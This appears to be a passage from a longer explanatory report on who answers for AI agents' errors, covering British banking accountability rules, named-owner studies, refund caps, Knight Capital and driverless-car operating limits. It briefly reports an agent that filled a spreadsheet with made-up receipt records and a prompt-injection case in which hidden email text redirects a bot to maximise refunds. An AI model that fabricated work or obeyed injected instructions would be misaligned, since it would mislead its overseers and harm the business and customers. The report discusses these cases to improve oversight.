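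Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Ships can cause great damage while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. This would require the agent to have a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, where others can find it and hold it to its duties. Weinstock also sees a possible role for personhood, although he prefers the term "incorporation".

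The main objection to making AI agents legal persons comes from history. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), looks at two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act by itself and may have no human behind it. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the central problem is enforcement.

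The comparison with ships supports her. Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable, is in one place and cannot leave once it is chained to a dock. An agent's software may be worth nothing to a buyer, and seizing one copy achieves little if others are running elsewhere. The agent's money is a better target, but only if a bank or exchange under the court's authority holds it. The court may then be able to freeze the account without declaring the agent a legal person.

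Making a system a legal person could also shield its owner from liability. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a legal person, the airline's defence might have succeeded, leaving Moffatt with a claim against a defendant with no money. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional where a legal rule requires intention, while keeping responsibility with humans. They argue that this achieves the practical aims of personhood without giving the system its own legal status. It would help a victim who can find the company behind the system but cannot show that any person there intended the harm. If the law treated a running agent as part of the estate, the heirs of Leibo's dead owner would also be easier to pursue. If nobody can trace an agent to anyone, neither proposal provides a party that can explain the error, and compensation would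 have to come from seized funds, an insurer or the public.

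## What changes when a named person must answer

A company can promise to answer for its errors without anyone inside it working differently. Making a named person answer for each kind of failure is meant to change how people work, because they may take more care over what they will have to explain. Britain has required this of its banks since March 2016, so banking has the longest record to examine.

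### How British banks assign duties

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It warned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which two regulators run together. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave towards customers and markets.

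The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how a bank must divide duties among its senior managers, each of whom the regulators must approve. Some duties come with the job. The chief of operations, for example, is responsible for internal operations and technology. The bank must assign other prescribed responsibilities, such as its approach to outsourcing and to whistleblowers, among its senior managers. Each manager has a Statement of Responsibilities setting out their duties. A Management Responsibilities Map covers the whole bank, which makes it easier to see a duty that nobody holds.

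Senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules in their area, or to stop a breach that has begun there, and the regulator has to prove that they failed to. They must also take reasonable steps when they delegate. This protects managers from being wrongly blamed, since those who did what the job reasonably required have a defence even if the bank failed.

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its supplier properly, and that he had too easily accepted the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The retailer's operations manager did something similar on a smaller scale by approving the refund agent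 after watching a demonstration.

The retailer could use the same kinds of documents without a regulator's involvement. A statement that makes the manager "responsible for the refund agent" would be too vague, because it would make her answer for everything the agent does, including the model's misreadings. A better statement would make her responsible for keeping the agent's policy file in line with the published returns policy, and for pausing the agent when the two differ. A map of such statements would show whether anyone is responsible for checking how often the agent misreads courier records.

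### What the evaluations found

The FCA's 2019 *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* drew on interviews with 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, and with trade associations and regulators. Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that no list could cover every situation. It did not check the interviewees' statements against their firms' documents.

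The PRA's larger evaluation a year later combined a survey of 140 firms and their senior managers with interviews, regulatory data and a survey of its own supervisors. Of those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and about 70% of supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because a regulator was asking the firms it regulates whether its rules worked. The PRA acknowledges this problem and also cites a survey of bank employees by the independent Banking Standards Board. In 2019, 66% of those employees agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, up from 58% in 2016. Employees have less reason than firms to flatter the regulator, but most firms told the FCA that they had begun changing their culture before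 the regime started, so the rise may have other causes.

The most recent of these studies, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), reports more mixed results. Eight years after the regime began, Hickman and Brener interviewed people who had put it into practice or were subject to it. The interviewees agreed that documentation and accountability had improved, but disagreed about culture and professionalism. They also had the impression that firms had made an intense effort in 2016 and that regulators had since turned their attention elsewhere.

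All three studies rely mainly on self-reports, and none has a comparison group. The regime's staggered start could provide one. Banks joined in 2016, but most firms regulated only by the FCA, such as asset managers, did not join until December 2019. A researcher could compare misconduct in the two groups between those dates, although banks were also adjusting to new rules on pay and on the separation of retail banking.

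Penalties have been rare. By late 2020 the PRA had opened investigations into 26 people since January 2016, and 16 of those investigations were still open. The cases it had brought by then mostly concerned older standards. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 such notices about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts. This could mean that senior managers behave well or that firms avoid reporting them. Few of Hickman and Brener's interviewees seem to have minded the lack of enforcement, except for the signal it sends.

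In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators opened consultations on making the regime lighter. The government wanted to halve the administrative burden and move the rules on certifying staff below the top level out of statute, while keeping the regime focused on named senior managers.

There is evidence that writing down who holds which duty makes it easier to find the right person. Supervisors now routinely ask a bank which senior manager is responsible for fixing a given problem. It is still unknown whether banks fail less often as a result.

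### Calling the agent an employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Of these, 23% said their company listed AI agents, as it would a named person, on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does what. Wiles and colleagues then tested in an experiment whether listing an agent this way affects how carefully managers check its work.

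In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Finance managers received budget reports and the others job descriptions. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but the stated author varied. A third of the managers read that an AI tool had drafted the documents, another third that the author was ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that reported to them and appeared on the organisation chart, and the rest that it was a human employee called Alex. Of the 1,261 people surveyed, 857 took part in the experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

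Across all 813, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. It did make a difference among managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on a chart:

| Managers whose firms list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Asked for a second reviewer when this could cost them | 50% | about 72% |
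| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The accuracy score, F1, combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. Wiles and colleagues report that it fell 16%, from 0.44 to 0.37. Requests for a second reviewer rose from 50% to 72%, a relative increase of 44%.

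*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, the consulting firm BCG's summary of an article by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, gives a different figure of 18% fewer errors found. This most likely refers to the share of errors caught, which fell by about 19% in the March version of the study, rather than to the combined score. The summary also mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers but omits that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the group with the "AI employee" found fewer errors, as if this were true of all the managers. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, written for an MIT research centre, notes that the effect was limited to a subgroup, as does HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July 2026 version of the study and still gives about 16%.

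The subgroup result needs some caution. If 23% of those who finished the experiment came from such firms, there were only about 60 of these managers per label. The statistical evidence is weaker for the shift in responsibility than for the fall in accuracy. Companies chose whether to put agents on their charts, so managers at those that did may differ in other ways. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, the technology industry and daily use of AI did not explain the pattern.

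Emma Wiles told HCAMag that managers who requested extra reviews were "just kind of kicking it down the road". But the experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second reviewer if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught more, so those who caught fewer had good reason to ask. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label also made managers' decisions about when to ask more accurate. Both explanations may be right, since a manager who checks less and asks for help more often is being sensible about her own review while passing the work to a colleague.

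Wiles and colleagues advise companies to pair every agent with a human owner who is explicitly accountable for it. The advice is reasonable, but they did not test it. Their experiment varied who had supposedly written the documents, and the manager had to sign them off in every version. An easy lesson for the retailer is to avoid giving the refund agent a human name and a job title. If the support team starts saying that "Rosie" refused the coffee machine refund, fewer people may ask who let the agent's policy file go out of date.

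### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Naming a person helps little if that person is simply whoever deals with the customer. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use AI systems at work. The doctors among them could overrule the software and remained responsible for the decision, but the five finance workers had to tell customers why an automated system had approved or refused their loans.

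One banker described customers who wanted an explanation from the person in front of them, even though the system had made the decision. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologize to the second. Two branch managers described bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters, which in their experience deserved different treatment, but the system gave them little way to record the exception. Lee and colleagues call this everyday form of the moral crumple zone an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker still answers for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the software.

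These workers wanted explanations they could pass on. It would have helped the loan officer to know which change in the customer's finances would have led to approval, but not that the system was 80% confident. Similarly, the refund agent's support clerk needs to see that the agent applied a 30-day limit, so she can compare it with the 60 days on the website and send the case to someone who can correct it.

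Sixteen interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Every worker in the sample who had to explain an AI's decision worked in finance, so the difficulty may come partly from lending itself. Lee and colleagues did not interview customers or the people who chose the systems.

*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), a longer study with similar findings, followed a large German bank from 2019 to 2025. The bank's loan officers could not override the automated system but had to justify its decisions to customers. The system explained each rejection in a few bullet points that often made no sense to the officers. For example, it might cite an "unstable financial situation" for a customer with a steady income and no open loans.

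The officers feared they would lose their standing as experts if they admitted their confusion, so many hid the system's role. They cited familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history or stricter income limits because of inflation, even when these had nothing to do with the decision. Customers noticed that the reasons did not fit their circumstances, and some moved to another bank.

On paper, this bank had a named person who explained every decision. In Bovens's terms, an actor gave an account to a forum, but the account was invented. An invented explanation is worse than none, because a customer who believes that a weak credit history was the problem will spend months trying to repair it and never challenge the real error.

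### When answerability improves judgment

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychology experiments and found that having to justify themselves makes people think harder and more self-critically only under specific conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they reached the decision more than about how it turned out. It also helps if people do not know what the audience wants to hear.

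People who know the views of the person they must answer to tend to drift towards those views. If they learn only after a decision that they must explain it, they tend to defend it. An operations manager who answers to a finance director with a target for low refund totals knows what the director wants. She would probably review the agent more honestly if she answered to someone who asks how she checked it and has no stake in the total.

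*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability reduces over-reliance on machines. Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave wrong instructions, while other instruments showed the correct information. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

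The result for professionals was less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance, which made no detectable difference. Pilots in either group who said they felt accountable did cross-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. With only 25 pilots, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. It is still a reason not to expect much from naming someone as responsible when they already take the job seriously.

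### The case against personal answerability

A person who expects blame can reduce their own risk of it in ways that help nobody else. Some banks told the FCA that there had been a culture of fear in the regime's early days, though it had largely faded by 2019. Banks also tightened their approval of new products, which may have made them more averse to risk. The FCA did not consider that necessarily bad, and it may not be bad for a bank.

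People often protect themselves from blame by agreeing with an AI system. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually accepted the system's recommendation, because anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others. If people have to justify their decisions only when they disagree with the software, holding them personally accountable makes them more likely to over-rely on it.

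The effect also depends on which errors the person answers for. Suppose the retailer disciplines the operations manager for refunds that the agent should not have paid, but nobody counts wrongful refusals. She could improve her record by telling the software firm to make the agent stricter. Wrongful payments might fall from 40 a month to 10 while wrongful refusals rise from 60 to 200, leaving customers worse off.

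Fear also leads people to hide mistakes. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found that units with better-rated nurse managers recorded more medication errors, probably because nurses there felt safer reporting them. Eight units is a small sample, but the finding shows why an organisation that judges people by their recorded errors may end up recording fewer errors without making fewer.

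To address this concern, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, independent of the regulator that can punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

In his essay *Accountability Sinks* (2025), the software engineer Martin Sustrik accepts Davies's account of how such structures let organisations mistreat people, but argues that some of them are useful. One example is the blameless post-mortem, in which engineers investigate what in the system allowed an outage and do not punish whoever typed the wrong command. Because the process absorbs the blame, engineers are free to act quickly in an emergency and to be honest afterwards.

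This is a good argument against punishing individuals for honest mistakes, but a much weaker one against having an answerable party. The airline still compensates its passengers however freely its pilots report mistakes, and an internet company whose engineers hold blameless post-mortems still owes its customers a working service. Sustrik's useful sinks protect people inside an organisation from one another, whereas the sinks Davies describes protect the organisation from everyone outside it.

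Preventing accidents and assigning blame can therefore have separate procedures. International rules make prevention the only purpose of an air accident investigation and leave blame to other proceedings. American law also bars the use of the federal accident board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Investigators can then ask a pilot what happened without also building a case against her, while courts and regulators can still gather their own evidence.

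Anyone at the retailer, including the web team member who forgot to mention the new returns policy, could report an error by the refund agent without risking discipline. The customer would get her $240 in any case. The operations manager would answer for whether someone read the report, found the outdated file and corrected it within, say, two working days. She would then be judged on how she works, as Lerner and Tetlock's review recommends.

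The separation is harder to maintain in a small company, where the person who reads the reports may also decide on promotions. It also should not protect someone who deliberately conceals a fault or ignores the same report five times, because it is meant for honest mistakes.

### What a named owner needs

The owner first needs the authority to stop the system. Montgomery, writing about software that screens job applicants, argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the overseer can contest, overrule or explain the software's output. An overseer who can only approve is evidence that the company followed a procedure, but not that anyone is accountable. The German loan officers could not reliably do any of those three things. The refund agent's owner should be able to pause it at any hour, on her own judgment, without first proving that something is wrong. If an unnecessary pause delays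 300 refunds, her director should accept the delay as part of running the agent safely.

She also needs information that could reveal a fault, which is harder to provide than a dashboard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal. A chart of the refund agent's response times and approval rate could have looked normal throughout the holidays, but a daily comparison between the policy file and the returns page would have exposed the mismatch on the first day.

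The time needed for checking is easy to overlook. If the agent decides 5,000 claims a month and a proper check takes three minutes, checking all of them would take 250 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. Checking a sample of 200 would take ten hours. If the retailer makes her the owner on top of her existing work, it should say which ten hours of that work she can drop.

Finally, she needs a budget, because many faults that are cheap to find are expensive to fix. In the month with 100 errors, the stale policy file alone cost the retailer $1,800. If the software firm charged $4,000 to make the agent read the live returns page, the repair would pay for itself in less than three months at that rate. To get it done, she must be able to approve the spending or quickly reach someone who can.

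An owner who lacks any of these should be able to decline the role in writing and say what is missing. Her director would then be responsible for the agent until he supplies what is missing or takes the agent out of service.

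## Setting limits on what the system may do

It is fairer to make the operations manager answer for the refund agent if she knows in advance how much damage it can do. The retailer therefore has to define the agent's scope of action, meaning which actions it may take, for what amounts, and where and when. Written limits also help identify who should answer for an error. If the error happens within the limits, whoever set them should explain why they were so wide. If the agent exceeds them, whoever had to enforce them should explain why nothing stopped it.

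| What happened | Who answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The error fell inside a written limit | Whoever set the limit | The limit is $200 and the agent wrongly pays $150. The manager who chose $200 explains her choice. |
| The error fell outside a written limit | Whoever had to enforce the limit | The agent pays $900. The software firm, which had agreed to block such payments, explains why it didn't. |
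| Nobody wrote a limit | Whoever put the system to use without one | The agent starts sending out gift vouchers, which nobody had considered. The retailer answers. |

The retailer answers to its customers in all three cases, and the table only settles who answers behind it.

A person can answer for a limit without having done anything wrong. Suppose the manager knew that the agent misreads one record in 200, and set the limit at $200 because the retailer could afford to lose that much now and then. That is a good explanation for an occasional wrongful payment of $150. But the table can attribute a limit to the wrong person, for example if the finance director chose the limits and the manager only signed them.

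### Kinds of limit

Designers can limit a system in several ways, and most systems need more than one:

- Permitted actions: the agent can look up orders and issue refunds, but it has no tool for changing a customer's bank details.
- Amounts: it can pay up to $200 per refund. It also needs a limit per customer, or someone could split a $600 claim into three.
- Rates: it can pay at most 50 refunds an hour.
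- Places and times: it handles only domestic orders, and only while support staff are at work.
- Reversible actions only: it can issue store credit, which the retailer can cancel, but not a bank transfer.
- Automatic stop: a program switches the agent off if, say, it pays three times as many refunds in an hour as it usually does.
- Handover: it passes a claim to a person if the claim is over the limit or the records conflict.

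A $200 limit on payments would have sent the $240 claim for the missing parcel to a person, who might have noticed the signature. It would not have helped the customer with the coffee machine, because a refusal involves no payment. To protect customers like her, the retailer needs limits on refusals too. It could require a person to confirm any refusal of a claim above $100, or stop the agent when its refusal rate rises by half.

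Limits on actions also don't ensure that the agent performs a permitted action correctly. *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was supposed to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet. It couldn't process the receipts, so it filled the spreadsheet with plausible but made-up records, including restaurant names.

### Instructions and enforcement

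If the retailer writes "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, the language model will usually follow the rule, but not always. The model reads the rule together with the customer's message, and Kleppe and colleagues point out that language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other text. An attacker can therefore hide new instructions in an email. In one of their examples, an attacker changes a customer service bot's goal to issuing as many refunds as possible.

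Putting a separate program between the agent and the payment system is safer. The program compares each request with the limit and rejects anything above it, regardless of the model's reasoning. The agent must not be able to edit the program or its settings.

Enforcing the limit separately also makes it easier to tell who is responsible for an error. If a $900 refund goes through, the program that enforces the limit failed or someone configured it wrongly, and whoever runs that program has to answer for the mistake. If the limit existed only in the instructions, the software firm could blame the model, the AI company could blame the firm's wording, and both could blame the customer's message.

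A simple program can only enforce limits on things it can measure, such as an amount, a date or a count. It could have checked whether the courier's record contained a signature before the agent paid for the missing parcel, but it can't decide whether a customer's photograph shows a manufacturing fault. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests using fixed rules for explicit restrictions and a language model to judge ambiguous cases, with a person approving the riskiest actions. The paper illustrates this with a customer service email agent but does not test it. A second model may misread the same things as the first, so it is a useful extra check but a poor substitute for a fixed limit.

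### What a cap saves and what it costs

The most the agent can wrongly pay before anyone notices is the number of refunds per hour, times the largest refund, times the hours between checks. If it can pay 50 refunds an hour of up to $200 each, and someone checks its payments every four hours, the exposure is

50 × $200 × 4 = $40,000

A daily cap reduces this to $5,000. An agent that went completely wrong would reach the cap after 25 refunds, or half an hour. The cap should apply to any 24-hour period, because if it resets at midnight, a fault that begins at 11 p.m. could cost $10,000 before the next check.

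The cap does little to prevent small, steady losses. If the agent wrongly pays one $100 claim every day and the checks miss it, the retailer loses $36,500 in a year without reaching the cap.

The cap also delays refunds that customers are owed. Suppose the agent grants 100 refunds on an ordinary day, averaging $45 each. The total is $4,500, so the cap has no effect. In the week after the holidays, refunds double to 200 a day, worth $9,000. The agent reaches the cap after 111 refunds, and 89 customers have to wait.

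A clerk who spends three minutes on each claim could handle those 89 in about four and a half hours. If no clerk is available, the retailer will end the week owing $28,000. On an ordinary day the agent has only $500 left under the cap, so it would need another 56 days to clear the backlog. The retailer should plan for clerks to take over claims once the agent reaches the cap, and schedule enough of them for the busy week. Or the manager could raise the cap to $10,000 for that week, with an end date, and answer for the larger exposure.

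### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the country's stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

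Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 its technicians missed one of the router's eight servers when they installed new code. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched on the old function.

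On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function. With no working counter, the server kept sending new orders for each of them, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the router:

- Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not linked the account to any automatic block.
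- A price cap rejected orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened, as it had these.
- The monitoring screen relied on staff to notice a problem. It did not display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the fault. An automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately. It might sometimes have blocked legitimate trades too, because the account held positions from several sources.

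Knight's staff also lacked a procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

Knight was already subject to the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), which was meant to prevent such losses. The rule requires a broker to have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size, or duplication of other orders. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It may let certain customers run some of the other legal checks, but it remains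 responsible for those checks.

The rule also requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify every year that they comply. A chief executive who signs the certification has to answer for a missing block, even though a technician would have built it.

At Knight, the certification achieved very little. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls did comply. The SEC found that this wording was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar error. The reviews behind these statements mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

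Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement of the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The order penalized the firm but not its chief executive. A certification would be more useful if the person signing it had to see the limit work. The refund agent's manager, for example, could request a $201 test refund and watch the program reject it before she signs.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether others could send erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The retailer would repeat this mistake if it changed 30 days to 60 in the agent's policy file and did nothing else.

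### Where a driverless car may drive

Engineers call the limits on a driverless car its operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives the usual definition, which is the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include the weather, area, time of day and type of road. Another glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the road is well marked and not under construction.

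Guidance from the University of York also requires the car to detect when the conditions of its domain no longer hold, and then to hand control to a human driver or reach a safe state, for example by stopping. Detection is often the difficult part. A car can check its location against a map, but a construction zone may have appeared since the map was last updated.

California makes the manufacturer answer for both the limits and their enforcement. The state Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a manufacturer to describe in its permit application the domain in which its cars will drive themselves, and to certify that they are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. The manufacturer needs approval before it adds a type of road, a new area or different hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Britain's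 Automated Vehicles Act similarly requires each authorisation to specify locations and circumstances (Milligan, 2024, *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

The regulator can also limit where and how a system operates. In April, the California DMV announced that it could now restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars drive (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

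In November 2026, the DMV used this kind of power against Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco area. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a part of U.S. Route 101 closed for construction. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing.

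Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well. Its cars continued to operate on California's city streets. The DMV will lift the restriction once the company shows it has corrected the problem.

If the approved domain included construction zones, it was too wide, and Waymo has to explain why it proposed that domain. The DMV would share responsibility because it approved the domain. If the domain excluded construction zones, Waymo's cars did something the company had certified they could not do. Waymo has to answer in either case, so the DMV could act within a week without first establishing the technical cause.

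It is less clear that narrowing a system's domain leads to a lasting repair. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that after Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May, the DMV imposed restrictions and corrective actions were taken. These measures did not prevent the incidents in November. Barring the cars from freeways protects the people who work there, but the company still has to fix the fault.

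California now also lets local emergency officials set limits. They can tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The official answers for drawing the boundary around the wrong streets, and the manufacturer answers for a car that stays inside because the company never passed on the message.

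### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

An operational design domain limits where a car may drive, but two cars may still collide inside it, and someone must then decide which was to blame. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed rules that determine blame before a crash happens. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

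Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident. A car with others on all sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. But a car can be careful enough never to cause an accident, and RSS defines that care, which lawyers call the duty of care, mathematically.

They also doubted that test driving alone could prove a car safe. To show that the car causes a fatal accident less than once in a billion hours of driving, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the software.

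The best-known RSS rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and it accelerates at a rate of at most a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

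The formula assumes the worst case. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared:

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
2. The rear car accelerates for half a second before it responds. It covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
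3. It then brakes gently and needs another 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
4. The rear car has travelled 65.4 metres and the front car 25, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below about 40 metres, the rear car has to make the proper response under RSS, which here means braking at a rate of at least b₁ once the response time is over. After a crash, the party that failed to make the proper response is responsible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies these rules, explains that when two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have to brake and they share the responsibility.

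This gives investigators an agreed protocol, like the one PeerReview needs to identify a faulty machine. If they have the cars' speeds and positions, they no longer have to argue about whether a driver was "too close".

One objection is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum gap in the example falls from 40 metres to 22, so whether a car following at 30 metres breaks the rule depends on which value is chosen. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) states that the minimum distance follows from simple physics if the response time, acceleration and braking are known. On a real road, these depend on the tyres, the load and the rain.

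Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that companies will have to settle these values with regulators. Cautious values make the rule safer but leave long gaps that other drivers will cut into. The values also determine who is to blame, so carmakers have a financial interest in them. A regulator that approves the values has set a limit, and should have to explain that limit if cars that obey the rule keep crashing.

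Another objection is that RSS assumes the car's sensors locate everything correctly. Its guarantee covers the car's decisions but not sensor errors, which need separate treatment. If the car ahead is 30 metres away but the sensors put it at 60, the rear car may follow the rule according to its own measurements and still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose reducing such errors by having at least two independent systems detect every object. The refund agent has the same weakness, since it can apply the returns policy perfectly to a courier's record it has misread.

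RSS has influenced later standards but has not become a general legal test of blame. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what safety models for automated vehicles should assume about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. The standard does not make RSS compulsory or set numerical values for these assumptions.

### How limits fail

Limits often widen without anyone deciding to widen them. Kleppe and colleagues, of BCG, warn that organisations give a successful agent more autonomy or new abilities as a natural next step, often without a full review. Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit from $200 to $300 for a sale on expensive mixers, and a month later doubles the number of refunds allowed per hour to 100 to clear a backlog. Each change looks small, but without a daily cap the exposure between checks has risen from $40,000 to $120,000.

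California's rules for driverless cars guard against this by requiring approval for each expansion. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* shows the permitted areas before and after one such approval, in November 2025. The retailer could keep a similar record on a single page, listing the old and new limits, the reason, the date and who approved the change. It should recalculate the exposure each time.

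Other limits are too loose to matter. If the agent normally pays out $4,500 a day, a daily cap of $50,000 would let it pay out eleven times the usual amount before reaching the limit, even though the cap would look responsible in a policy document. The manager can choose a better cap by setting it slightly above the totals for the busiest days of the past year.

If a limit is too tight, people will look for a way around it. If the $5,000 cap stops the agent every afternoon in January, the support team will soon ask someone to switch the cap off, and it may still be off in March, when a real fault appears. The retailer should count how many legitimate refunds each limit delays, and make it easier to raise a limit for a week than to remove it. Any override should expire automatically. Until it does, the person who approved it answers for what the agent pays above the old limit.

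## Linking each action to the person who authorised it

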